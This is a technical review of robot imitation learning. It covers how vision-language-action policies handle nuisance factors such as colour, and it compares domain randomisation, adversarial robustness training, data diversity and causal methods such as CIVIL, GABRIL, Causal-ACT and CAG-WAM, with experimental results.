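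A policy may store accurate information that has no effect on its actions. For example, a network could store the bowl's position in $h_1$ and its colour in $h_2$, and compute its action as $2h_1$. A probe would recover the colour perfectly, but changing $h_2$ would never change the action. Grant and colleagues found a related effect in π0.5. When they replaced its activity with a simplified reconstruction that kept over 95% of the variation, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Most of the readable information remained, but the reconstruction had lost details that the movement depended on.

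### Changing the internal activity

Researchers can test whether a policy uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing whether the policy's actions change. Chavan and colleagues tested one of their policies that received a picture of the target. When they replaced the picture with one of a distractor, the arm chose the distractor in 35% to 91% of trials, up from at most 1%.

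Häon, Stocking and colleagues made such changes inside the network in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They found patterns of activity associated with words for speed and direction, then strengthened those patterns while the model was running, which changed the robot's behaviour without further training. This is better evidence that the network uses the patterns than a probe can give. However, a pattern could make an arm move faster without encoding that speed can spill a full cup.

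Grant and colleagues found a similar way to control the goal. In four of the five VLA models, editing the activity where the instruction was missing made the policy pursue the right goal, while random edits of the same kind did not.

Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and copied it into the model while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the movement of the recorded task. On a real arm, they also moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm closed its gripper at the old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there. They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed places and does not track objects.

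The experiment does not quite show that the policy memorised positions. It overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the model's 18-layer action component at every moment with a recording made when the object was in its old place. These layers are so close to the output that they nearly determine the action, so the recording would naturally send the arm to the old place. Without the overwriting, the same policy went to the object's new position. A simpler observation in the paper is better evidence. After someone moved a basket five centimetres, a fine-tuned policy put the soup down outside it.

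### Results that would support or refute a causal model

A useful test must distinguish a policy that represents how its actions lead to results from one that has only learned suitable responses. Repainting the bowl does not do this, because either kind of policy could pass or fail. Changes that require a different action are more informative, provided the policy can detect the change and was not trained on it.

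| Test | With a causal model that guides action | With learned responses only |
|---|---|---|
| The policy sees that a familiar bowl is now oily | It grips harder on the first attempt | It grips as before |
| Someone glues the bowl to the table and the policy observes a failed lift | It stops lifting or tries something else | It repeats the lift |
| A probe looks for the results of actions the policy did not choose | The predictions are correct and differ between actions | The probe recovers only the usual result |
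| Researchers edit an internal prediction from "will hold" to "will slip" | The grip changes to prevent a slip | The grip stays the same or changes at random |

Any one of these results could have another explanation. For example, a policy might grip oily things harder because a demonstrator once did. Success across many mechanisms would be harder to explain in other ways. In the extreme case, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that does well under every shift must have learned an approximate causal model.

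Testing whether a policy lacks a causal model would require the same care that the researchers took with Nim. Testers would have to give the policy the bowl's position in a form it can use, make the change in friction or weight visible, and confirm that the arm can perform the new movement. If the policy still acted as before, they could conclude that its grip isn't guided by knowledge of friction or weight, though it might still understand some other part of the task.

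The published experiments do not establish whether these policies have a causal model. OpenVLA-OFT's 40 failures were reported without such checks, so they do not show that it lacks one. The probes of OpenVLA did not test predictions about actions it never took, and the steering experiments changed speeds and goals, not expectations about what an action would do.

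## Training on more varied appearances

A policy can lift a red bowl without any causal model of lifting, as long as it has not learned to rely on colour. Engineers try to prevent that reliance by varying nuisance factors, such as colour, in the training data until those factors no longer predict the action.

### How random colours break a correlation

In the example of the two helpers, when every bowl on the left is black and every bowl on the right is white, the 1,000 recordings fit the colour rule and the position rule equally well. Software now makes one copy of each recording, randomly colours the bowl in the copy black or white with equal probability, and keeps the recorded action. Training uses both the originals and the copies.

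| | Black bowl | White bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 750 | 250 |
| Right | 250 | 750 |

The colour rule now gives the correct action in 1,500 of 2,000 cases, and the position rule gives it in all 2,000. The copies include black bowls on the right, which the helpers never provided.

The coin toss is an intervention on colour, $do(C=c)$ with $c$ chosen at random. Among the copies, the action $a$, the position $b$ and the colour $c$ therefore satisfy

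$$P(a,b,c)=P(c)\,P(a,b)$$

This holds because colour doesn't affect where the bowl stands or what the demonstrator does. The demonstrator would have reached the same way for a bowl of the other colour, so the engineer can keep the recorded action.

The correlation does not have to disappear. If the policy's estimate of position indicates the correct side 90% of the time, adding one copy of each recording is enough, because colour then indicates the correct side only 75% of the time. The most accurate policy therefore follows its position estimate when the two disagree. Adding seven copies instead of one lowers the figure for colour to about 56%.

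Variety that depends on the task does not have this effect, as Xing and colleagues found when they gave every task its own viewpoint.

### Random textures and edited recordings

Simulators make this kind of variation easy to produce. Tobin and colleagues popularised the method in 2017 under the name domain randomisation. They rendered tabletop scenes with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, and also varied the lights, the camera and the distracting objects. The idea was that a network trained on enough varied scenes would work on real ones as if they were another variation. A network trained only on these images could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

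That network estimated positions, and separate motion-planning software worked out how to reach them. Randomisation therefore improved only the system's vision. The agent with the good grasping model and poor vision would need the same kind of improvement.

Real recordings are harder to vary, because someone has to repaint the objects or edit the images. Older software shifts the colours of the whole image, crops it or adds noise. Image and video generators can change one object or redraw the whole scene, as in Kim and colleagues' redrawn copies. Tinting the whole image and recolouring one object break different correlations. A tint changes the bowl and the table together, so a policy that looks for the darkest object on the table would still find the black bowl, but it would fail if someone painted the bowl white.

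A generator can also introduce errors that a simple tint cannot. If it draws the rim of the bowl a centimetre too far to the left, the recorded action no longer matches the image, and the policy learns to miss.

### Training for the same action on altered inputs

Training on random alterations does not always help. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested π0 on LIBERO with 17 kinds of disturbance. A version trained on randomly chosen alterations of its images and instructions had an average success rate of 61.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's 62.6%. It did better with dead pixels but worse with several other changes, including colour jitter. Guo and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to a few easy alterations.

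Their own method, RobustVLA, chooses the alterations more carefully. π0 refines random noise into an action, much as a diffusion policy does, and its network learns the direction $u$ that leads from the noise to the recorded action. If $v_\theta(o)$ is the network's output for observation $o$, and $\omega(o)$ is an altered version of that observation, the part of the training loss that concerns inputs is

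$$\lVert v_\theta(o)-u\rVert^2+\max_{\omega}\lVert v_\theta(\omega(o))-u\rVert^2$$

The target $u$ is the same in both terms, so the network has to produce the recorded action from the altered observation too. Searching every alteration at every step would be slow, so the method picks the type $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

Here $r_i$ is how much that type of alteration has recently raised the loss, $n_i$ is how often training has used it, and $n$ is the number of steps so far. The first term favours harmful alterations, and the second favours rarely used ones. Another part of the loss adds small errors to the recorded actions, chosen to be as damaging as possible.

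The table gives success rates in percent.

| Disturbance | π0 | Random alterations | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 72.3 | 92.7 |
| Colour jitter | 61.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Lighting | 94.3 | 89.0 | 95.6 |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| External force | 37.1 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

Without the rule for picking alterations, the average fell from 76.6% to 69.3%, so the rule accounted for part of the gain. Colour jitter improved much less than dead pixels did.

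On a real arm, RobustVLA also improved success under disturbances more than extra demonstrations did. In a task that involved picking up a blue bowl, π0's success rate under disturbances rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 60% with 50 and 65% with 100. RobustVLA reached 92.5% with the first 25. Without disturbances, both succeeded every time.

In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a mix of clean and altered data pulls a network in two directions, because it should attend to fine detail in clean images but ignore it in altered ones. Their method trains on alterations of increasing severity first, and then on clean data alone. On OpenVLA, this raised success under the visual alterations used in training from 47.0% to 51.3%. Mixing all the data in one stage reached 51.1%, so separating the stages made almost no difference there, though it helped more with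 altered instructions. Without the final stage on clean data, success fell to 45.0%, below the original 47.0%.

### Whether the gains reach other changes

If training on one set of alterations taught a policy to ignore irrelevant details in general, it should also help with other alterations. Xie and colleagues compared the two methods on the same disturbances at matched strengths.

| Model and disturbance | Ordinary model | RobustVLA | STRONG-VLA |
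|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, colour jitter | 31.0% | 38.1% | 69.3% |
| OpenVLA, Gaussian noise | 0.8% | 60.9% | 1.0% |
| π0, colour jitter | 61.7% | 69.5% | 93.3% |
| π0, Gaussian noise | 51.4% | 93.8% | 81.3% |

Both methods trained on colour changes and on noise, yet each protected OpenVLA well against only one of them. Xie and colleagues attribute RobustVLA's advantage on noise to its training on stronger noise. Training evidently has to cover the range of strengths that the robot will meet, as well as the type of change.

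Xie and colleagues also kept some disturbances out of training. The visual ones were forms of image noise that changed over time. Training on the other disturbances barely changed OpenVLA's success rate under this noise, from 68.56% to 68.63%, and they conclude that visual robustness does not carry over well. But the test could hardly have shown otherwise, because the ordinary model already did nearly as well with the noise as with clean images (70.25%), so there was almost no loss to recover.

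The gains did carry over to unfamiliar changes to the instructions, where there was more room for improvement, and success rose from 44.9% to 55.8%. Mentioning irrelevant objects in the instruction had cut π0's success to 3%. The training raised it to 23%, even though π0 had not been trained on such instructions.

RobustVLA gives another small positive result, a 3.7-point rise in success under external forces on the arm, which were not part of its training. Practice with faulty actions may explain this rise, since a push and a faulty action both put the arm in the wrong place. When Guo and colleagues trained a version only on errors in its actions, success with dead pixels doubled to 40.8%, but success with shifted images fell from 74.6% to 63.2%. Fei and colleagues found a similar limit in LIBERO-Plus, where training on new camera views and scenes helped much less with changes in the robot's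 starting pose.

### Collecting data in more places

All these methods require someone to list what to vary, and that person may forget things like reflections or tablecloths. Recording demonstrations in many real places removes the need for a list, because lighting, backgrounds, clutter and objects differ between places.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how many environments a policy needs to be trained in to work in new ones. People used hand-held grippers to record demonstrations of two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In the main experiment, they recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each environment. The researchers trained diffusion policies on different numbers of environments and demonstrations, then tested each policy in eight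 new environments with two new objects in each. Testers scored every stage of the task. They switched between several policies in random order, using the same starting positions for each, which made it harder for a tester to favour one.

The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score of 1 shrank roughly as a power of the number of environment-object pairs $X$:

$$1-\text{score}\approx\beta X^{-\alpha}$$

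For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. Since 32 pairs gave about 0.93, $\alpha$ is close to one half, and quadrupling the number of pairs would roughly halve the gap. The fit uses only six points, and the prediction extrapolates far beyond them.

More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Four people then recorded that many in one afternoon for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Success rates in new environments were between 85% and 92.5% for the four tasks.

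Varied recordings alone were not enough. On the pouring task, a policy scored 0.90 when its vision network was first trained on a large collection of ordinary images and then fully adapted to the robot data. It scored 0.03 without the earlier training and zero without the adaptation. Some of the policy's ability to recognise a bottle in a new kitchen therefore came from the ordinary images rather than the demonstrations.

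Each policy also learned only one task, so it could not use the background to infer which task to do. The study therefore does not test the shortcut that Xing and colleagues found in pooled data.

Another objection is the cost of training. Understanding AI argues that conventional automation has already taken over most individual jobs that justify heavy investment in training. An afternoon per task is a small investment by comparison, but a household robot needs to learn thousands of tasks, and harder ones may need more than 50 demonstrations in each place.

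### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tried to spread that cost across tasks. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model trained on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with other robots' data, images and text from the web, and descriptions of the steps in a task. The company tested it in three homes absent from the training data, with ten trials per task. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They made consistent progress in every home, though the company called the model "far from perfect". The scores measure the share of steps completed, so placing half the dishes in the sink counts for about 50%.

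The company also varied the number of homes and other locations in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Average performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with more locations. With 104 locations, the model's average performance was similar to that of a model trained on data from the test homes, so unfamiliar surroundings accounted for few of the remaining failures.

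Removing the web data made no significant difference to the household tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar categories of object. This supports Hausman's claim that knowledge from the web can influence the arm's movements.

Independent tests of π0.5 show limits to that breadth. It handled most new colours in Kowshik and colleagues' tests but not swapped objects, and shifting the camera lowered its success considerably in LIBERO-MAX. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, another generalist policy, also did much worse under the disturbances in LIBERO-MOR.

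*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model. The company tested it on 14 series of three to six instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, and it followed significantly more of the instructions than π0.5 did. The company also reports that its success rate is often above 90% on tasks from its training, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them.

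Two of the tests address the habit of inferring the task from the scene. In one, the researchers asked the robot to put trash in the dish bin and dishes in the trash bin, though the training data always showed the reverse. In the other, they asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, after recording only the reverse. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors on both. For the food task, it needed help from a second network, trained on web images, that generated a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

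Variety among tasks mattered as well as variety among rooms. Removing the 20% of the robot data with the most diverse tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random 20%. But variety in how people do a task can be harmful. Ai and colleagues found that adding slower and clumsier recordings of laundry folding could worsen performance unless each recording was labeled with its speed and quality. Clumsiness changes the action itself, so training cannot treat it as a nuisance factor.

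### Colours that the policy still needs

Random recolouring can hurt training when the instruction names a colour. For example, a robot may be told to take the black bowl from a table that also holds a white one. If software recolours both bowls at random but leaves the instruction unchanged, the word "black" no longer predicts which bowl the demonstrator took, so the policy can't learn from it which bowl to take.

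The remedy is to keep the instruction accurate when the colours change. If the software turns the target bowl green and the other bowl yellow, it must change the instruction to "pick up the green bowl". The policy can then learn to match the word to the colour without learning to prefer any particular colour. Kim and colleagues edited the instruction this way for their blue cubes.

Colours that no instruction mentions are harder to protect from recolouring. If ripeness determines how gently a robot should grip a tomato, random recolouring pairs green tomatoes with a gentle grip and red ones with a firm grip. To avoid this, the software would need a way to identify colours that matter to the task. Recording real tomatoes avoids the problem because their colour and softness stay linked. Xie and colleagues' final training stage on clean data may also restore some useful sensitivity to colour,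 but their tests do not measure the effect of colour separately.

### Coverage and understanding

Critics can accept all these gains and still object that the policy has only been trained on more cases. On this view, a robot works in a new kitchen because the kitchen resembles some of the hundred it trained in, and it would fail in a sufficiently unusual one.

Ai and colleagues partly accept this. Their data set is so large that they cannot be certain which tasks are new to the model, since a related skill may appear under another label. They suggest that π0.7 may mostly be remixing familiar skills, but argue that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation and is just as useful in practice.

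The best evidence in the π0.7 paper that the model does more than replay recordings comes from folding shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. People had taught the task on smaller arms, often with the gripper tilted. On the large arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth vertically, which suited their shape better, and succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time succeeded in 80.6%. The result shows that the model can adapt a movement to a different body, but not that it predicted what each grip would do to the cloth, since it may have learned vertical grips from other tasks on the same arms.

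Richens and Everitt's theorem applies only to agents that also do well under shifts that change the best decision. Training on varied appearances leaves out such shifts, because random colours and textures never change the best decision. A policy could therefore handle all of them perfectly without having learned that an oily bowl needs a firmer grip.

In recordings from a hundred homes, by contrast, some drawers stick, bowls vary in weight and cloth varies in stiffness, so the demonstrators had to act differently from one home to the next. A policy that copies the demonstrators well has to respond to some of the physical properties that determine whether an action works, at least where its cameras and joint sensors can detect them.

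## Building causal structure into robot learning

Recording demonstrations in a hundred homes can teach a robot that details such as tablecloths do not matter, but it is expensive. Researchers have tried to supply such knowledge more directly by letting the robot run experiments, asking the demonstrator what matters, extracting causal variables from images, or training the robot to predict the effects of its actions. Researchers call all of these methods "causal", but many identify the causes of the demonstrator's actions and reveal little about the effects of the robot's own actions.

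### Experiments in a simulator

A robot with access to a simulator can find out whether a feature matters by changing it. Suppose a simulated arm has a motion that lifts a bowl. The same motion still works if the simulator repaints the bowl, but misses if the simulator moves the bowl five centimetres. The policy therefore needs the bowl's position but not its colour.

Lee built two methods on this idea. CREST selects the inputs for a whole policy, while SCALE, which found the two block-stacking skills, selects them for each skill. The resulting policy never receives the irrelevant features, so changes in them cannot affect it. Lee came to this approach after training vision networks with domain randomisation.

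A robot that changes one feature at a time can miss features that matter. In the block-stacking experiment, the height of the obstructing block mattered only when it exceeded the target's. If the target is 6 centimetres tall and the obstruction is 2, increasing the obstruction's height to 4 makes no difference, and a robot that tried only this change would wrongly discard the feature. The experiments therefore have to start from many different scenes.

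The answers also depend on the simulator. If it gives wet and dry bowls the same friction, wetting a bowl will have no effect in simulation, and the robot will learn to ignore water. A simulator provides a list of named quantities such as positions and heights, whereas a real robot has to extract them from images.

### Choosing how each demonstration starts

Outside a simulator, people can rarely change one feature of a scene in the middle of a task, but they can usually choose how the task starts. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this to decide which image features a cloned policy should ignore. They start each demonstration from a random state. For each feature, they then look for a part of that state that is statistically related both to the feature in the first image and to the expert's next few actions. If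 there is none, they hide the feature from the policy. A feature $O$ stays only if some state variable $S$ satisfies

$$S_1\not\perp O_1\quad\text{and}\quad S_1\not\perp A_t\ \text{ for some } t\le H$$

Here $\not\perp$ means "is statistically related to", the subscripts count moments from the start, $A_t$ is the expert's action and $H$ is the longest time the expert takes to react.

In the brake-light example, researchers would place the pedestrian at random. In the first image, the driver has not reacted yet, so the light does not depend on where the pedestrian is, and the method hides the light. A moment later the driver has braked and the light does depend on the pedestrian, so the same test would wrongly keep it.

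Random starts matter because ordinary ones can contain correlations. The two helpers mostly put black bowls on the left, so colour would pass the test. If a coin flip decides the side while the helpers still choose the colours, colour is no longer related to position and the method hides it. But the coin flip also removes the correlation from the recordings, so ordinary cloning could learn the position rule too. Hiding the feature helps more with the brake light, because the light becomes correlated with braking again as soon as the driver acts.

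Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, the method never hides a feature that the expert uses. The method needs the true state at the start of each demonstration and image features that separate the nuisance factor from everything else, but unlike de Haan and colleagues' search, it needs neither a reward nor further answers from the expert.

The researchers tested the method on two simple simulated tasks in which the image showed the expert's previous action. In the first, a cart balanced a pole, and a square in the corner of the image changed colour with each action. A network compressed each image into three numbers, and the method hid only the one that described the square. In the second, an arm with two joints reached for a dot. Over five training runs per task, the policy controlled both systems much better than ordinary cloning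 did. On the cart, it did nearly as well as a policy for which the researchers had covered the square by hand. On the arm, a gap remained, probably because the network had not fully separated the features. The researchers measured control costs, which do not translate into success rates.

### Asking the demonstrator

The person who demonstrates a task usually knows what matters in it. With *CIVIL*, the teacher sticks small markers on the relevant objects beforehand and names relevant objects aloud while working. A camera tracks the markers, and vision software finds the objects in each image and blacks out everything else. One network, $f$, learns from the blacked-out images. It has to reproduce the teacher's actions and also output the positions of the markers. A second network, $c$, then learns to extract the same features from the full images by minimising

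$$\sum\lVert f(x,y')-c(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the state of the arm, $y$ the full image and $y'$ the blacked-out one. Software also paints the markers out of the recordings, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

In a user study, ten students taught a Franka arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each student gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech, or about 11 without. The researchers trained CIVIL on seven minutes of recordings with markers and speech (13 demonstrations) and behavioural cloning on seven minutes without them (15 demonstrations). CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of trials and behavioural cloning in about 40%.

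Less causal confusion may not explain all of CIVIL's gain over the cloned policy. The cup always started in the same place. The other objects on the table were placed at random, so the researchers had not built in a spurious correlation for the cloned policy to learn. Yet that policy failed to pick up the cup in 48% of the test scenes, compared with 15% for CIVIL. The researchers credit the markers with making the arm more precise at such moments.

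Four other tasks on the real arm did include such correlations. For example, a yellow cup stood behind a red button in every demonstration but not in every test. CIVIL did significantly better than two rival methods on these tasks, but the comparison did not include ordinary cloning. In simulation, the teacher's demonstrations showed a red block only at the sides of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the centre, while every rival succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, CIVIL had also learned from extra, randomly arranged scenes labelled with the block's position.

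The paper argues that compact features matter because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Its own linear model does not support this. With $d$ features and $N$ recorded moments, the expected squared error of the learned weights, added up over the features, is about

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_\epsilon^2}{N\sigma_\phi^2}$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the teacher's errors and $\sigma_\phi^2$ that of each feature. Keeping this error constant takes twice as many recordings for twice as many features. Removing irrelevant features still saves data, but much less than the paper claims.

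People also reveal what matters by looking at it. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where players looked and trained the policy's vision network to be most active in the same places. The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{BC}}+\frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \phi(\psi(o_i))-g_i\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{BC}}$ is the usual cloning loss, $g_i$ is a map of the player's gaze with $M$ points, $\psi(o_i)$ is the activity of the vision network, and $\phi$ converts that activity into a map of the same size. $\lambda$ sets how much the gaze counts. The gaze map includes glances from just before and after each frame, with less weight the further away they are. In the Atari games, a glance three frames away counts about a third as much as the current one. Once trained, the policy can be used without an eye tracker.

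On 15 Atari games, GABRIL scored on average 13.0% higher than behavioural cloning. When the images also displayed the player's previous action, the gain rose to 27.1%. This is some evidence that training with gaze protects against a misleading cue, but the protection was partial. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the cue still scored lower than behavioural cloning without it. In Qbert, the cue lowered behavioural cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597, while GABRIL scored 5,840 with the cue. In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on behavioural cloning by about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. The experiments did not include a robot arm.

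The method assumes that nuisance factors do not attract the expert's gaze, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit is not always true. They also say the method does not address the copycat problem, in which the misleading information comes from earlier frames.

Markers and gaze can both show that the bowl matters, but they may not help a robot handle a red bowl if every demonstration has a black one. A network that attends only to the bowl can still learn to locate its rim by looking for black. The teacher could say that colour does not matter, but CIVIL uses speech only to identify objects.

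### Learning causal variables from pixels

A robot could run its own experiments on colour and position if it had a separate variable for each. Researchers in causal representation learning try to extract such variables from raw images. This is difficult because several sets of variables can describe the same images equally well.

Suppose a bowl's position $z_1$ and its shade $z_2$ vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. A network could describe every image with two mixtures instead:

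$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The mixtures are also independent and standard normal, and a network can convert them back and produce exactly the same pictures, so more pictures would not help anyone choose between the two descriptions. Researchers call this the identifiability problem. It matters for a robot because $z_1=(z_1'-z_2')/\sqrt2$, so the policy needs both mixtures to find the bowl and cannot discard the colour by dropping one of them.

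Interventions can settle the question. If someone repaints the bowl and raises $z_2$ by 1, only one of the original variables changes, while both mixtures rise by about 0.71. A learner that knows each intervention affects a single variable can therefore reject the mixtures. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where an agent does not know which variables its actions affect. It assumes that each variable follows one mechanism when the agent interacts with it and another otherwise. Under some further conditions, this assumption is enough to identify the variables, and the method recovered them in simulated scenes. A household robot would still have few opportunities to learn about colour this way, since it can push a bowl but not repaint it.

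Differences between environments provide a weaker signal when nobody intervenes. Training can favour features $\phi(o)$ whose relation to the right action is the same in every environment $e$:

$$P^{e}(a\mid\phi(o))=P(a\mid\phi(o))\quad\text{for every } e$$

The policy with a poor view, described earlier, estimates the bowl's side correctly 90% of the time. In one kitchen, colour indicates the correct side in 98% of recordings, and in another in 92%. With ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both, the policy would follow colour, which is correct 95% of the time overall. A penalty on features whose reliability differs between kitchens would make the policy ignore colour and use its estimate of position. It would be less accurate on the training data, but random colours would not affect it.

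This works only if the reliability of a misleading cue differs between environments. If colour were an accurate cue 95% of the time in both kitchens, it would pass the test. The brake light would also pass, because in every city it comes on when the driver brakes.

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to do without separate variables, which they consider too hard to obtain for complex manipulation. Their method, Causal-ACT, applies de Haan and colleagues' subset search, with scored trial runs, to 153,600 image features in the imitation-learning policy ACT.

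In a simulated test of Causal-ACT, one robot arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to a second arm. Six irrelevant cubes stood in fixed places during training and were removed for the test. ACT's success rate fell from 89% to 23% when the cubes were removed, while Causal-ACT's fell only from 96% to 82%. A version that used a random subset of the features, without the search, reached 48%. Hiding features at random therefore seems to account for part of the gain, and choosing which features to hide seems to account for the rest.

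Chen and colleagues argue that mixed features are no obstacle, because the expert's action is still a fixed function of whichever features cause it. That is also true of the mixtures $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, but both cause the reach, so a correct search would keep both, and the colour with them. The test with the cubes may have been easier because each image feature belongs to a region of the picture, so the search can hide a region that contains an irrelevant cube. It can't hide a bowl's colour this way without also hiding its position, since both come from the same region.

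The experiments with learned variables in *BISCUIT*, on the cart and the jointed arm, and with Causal-ACT all took place in simulation. Chen and colleagues leave real robots to future work.

### Predicting what an action will do

World action models learn to predict future observations as well as actions, so they come closer to capturing physical effects, such as whether a bowl will slip. A robot cannot get this information from knowing why a demonstrator reached left. It can use a world action model's predictions to compare possible actions before it moves.

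Some of these models are "causal" in a different sense. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LingBot-VA, the model whose performance dropped least on the T-shirt with a new look in FabricBench. In its design, "causal" mainly means that the model computes each frame and action from earlier ones, never from later ones. Most language models are causal in this sense too. The restriction suits a robot, which has no access to future frames, but it does not distinguish what an action causes from what merely tends to follow it.

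A model that predicts video can learn spurious correlations just as a cloned policy can. The operator in the recordings always gripped the light bowl gently and the identical-looking heavy one firmly, so the model would learn that a bowl always rises after a gentle grip. A robot planning with this model would predict that a gentle grip will lift the heavy bowl. If every recording ends in success, the model may even predict success from the opening scene and make little use of the action.

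Developers have started to address both faults. *CAG-WAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. SelfWAM ties its predicted futures more closely to the robot's actions, and FACT adds failed attempts to the training data.

CAG-WAM itself uses "causal" to mean cause and effect. Its authors start from the fact that a predicted future mixes the effect of an action with changes that would have happened anyway. The current scene influences both the action the robot considers and how things develop without it, so it is a confounder. The model therefore predicts two futures from the same image, one with the candidate action $i$ and one without it. A scoring function rates both, and the difference is the action's "causal gain":

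$$G_i=Y_i-Y_{\text{env}}$$

Suppose the future without any new action scores 0.7, and two candidate actions lead to futures that score 0.6 and 0.5. A common training method compares each candidate with the group average, 0.55, and would encourage the first action even though it makes things worse. CAG-WAM compares each candidate with the future without any new action, which gives gains of −0.1 and −0.2, so it discourages both. Subtracting the same number from every score does not change the candidates' ranking, but it does change whether training rewards an action. In use, if an action's gain is below 0.05, the model generates a second version using the predicted futures and moves the original action 30% of the way towards it.

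CAG-WAM succeeded in 74.2% of trials on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 71.5% for Cosmos Policy, the next-best model. On LIBERO it succeeded in 99.8%, compared with 98.5% for both LingBot-VA and the better version of Cosmos Policy. These scores do not separate the effect of the causal gain from that of the additional training and the second attempt. The tests also did not measure how changes in appearance affect the model's performance.

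The calculation corrects for confounders visible in the current image, but a bowl's weight is not visible. The same learned predictor produces both futures. If it has learned that bowls always rise after a gentle grip, the calculated gain for gripping a heavy bowl gently will be too high.

### Programs that state what depends on what

A language model can also control a robot by writing a program that calls ready-made functions for vision and movement. CaP-Agent0 is an agent of this kind. A simple program for the bowl might be:

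```
bowl = find("bowl")
move_to(bowl.rim)
grip(force=5)
lift(height=10)
```

Anyone who reads the code can see that the hand goes to the rim and that colour can affect the movement only through the function `find`. If the arm misses a red bowl, a tester can check the position that `find` returned instead of inferring the fault from the arm's behaviour. In a VLA model or a world action model, the dependence of movement on colour is spread over millions or billions of parameters.

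A program's explicit assumptions can still be wrong. This program grips every bowl with 5 newtons, so it would drop the heavy one. A better program would encode some causal knowledge about force by checking for a slip and tightening the grip. However, `find` is usually a neural network, and like any other vision system it may misjudge where the rim of a red bowl is. Some skills, such as smoothing a crumpled cloth, are also hard to break down into a few calls to existing functions.

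### Causal methods compared with plain variety

Many of these experiments compare a causal method with training that does nothing about misleading features, so they do not show whether putting the same effort into varied data would have achieved more.

Chen and colleagues compared Causal-ACT with domain randomisation. They trained ACT on scenes with one to six irrelevant cubes in random places and colours, where the probability of $i$ cubes was proportional to $i^k$. A larger $k$ means more cubes on average, which makes the training scenes less like the test scenes, which had none.

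| Training | Scenes with all six cubes | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, fixed cubes | 100% | 23% |
| ACT, random cubes, $k=\infty$ | 100% | 34% |
| ACT, random cubes, $k=6$ | 69% | 48% |
| ACT, random cubes, $k=3$ | 49% | 61% |
| ACT, random cubes, $k=0$ | 17% | 91% |
| Causal-ACT, fixed cubes | 100% | 82% |

Moving and recolouring the cubes barely helped when there were always six of them. Varying the number of cubes evenly helped a great deal, and that version of ACT beat Causal-ACT. Causal-ACT did well without any of these varied scenes, which would be valuable when nobody can foresee how conditions will change. But the comparison was unequal, because randomisation required far more data, according to the paper, and Causal-ACT had access to scored trial runs that the other policies lacked.

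The CIVIL study gave both kinds of policy the same amount of teaching time, which is a fair basis for comparison. But the teachers did not use the cloned policy's time to collect varied data. The coffee machine stood in only two places during training, and they could have moved it around in the time spent attaching markers for CIVIL. In CIVIL's simulations, one rival method learned its image features from cropped, flipped and recoloured pictures and did worse than CIVIL. That method was given no information about which objects mattered, and its vision network stayed fixed while the policy trained.

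GABRIL's tests allow a closer comparison because the methods used game recordings from the same data set. One rival method, OREO, added artificial variety by hiding random objects in the training images. In the ordinary games, OREO and GABRIL each raised scores by 13.0% on average, and the two together raised them by 21.9%. In the games with a misleading cue, OREO raised scores by 11.3%, GABRIL by 27.1% and the combination by 29.3%. Information about what matters therefore helped more than hiding random objects when there was a known misleading cue, and about as much when there was not.

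Causal knowledge can also guide which factors to vary in training demonstrations. Guo and colleagues describe a method called RoCoDA that creates new demonstrations by changing factors assumed to be irrelevant to the task.

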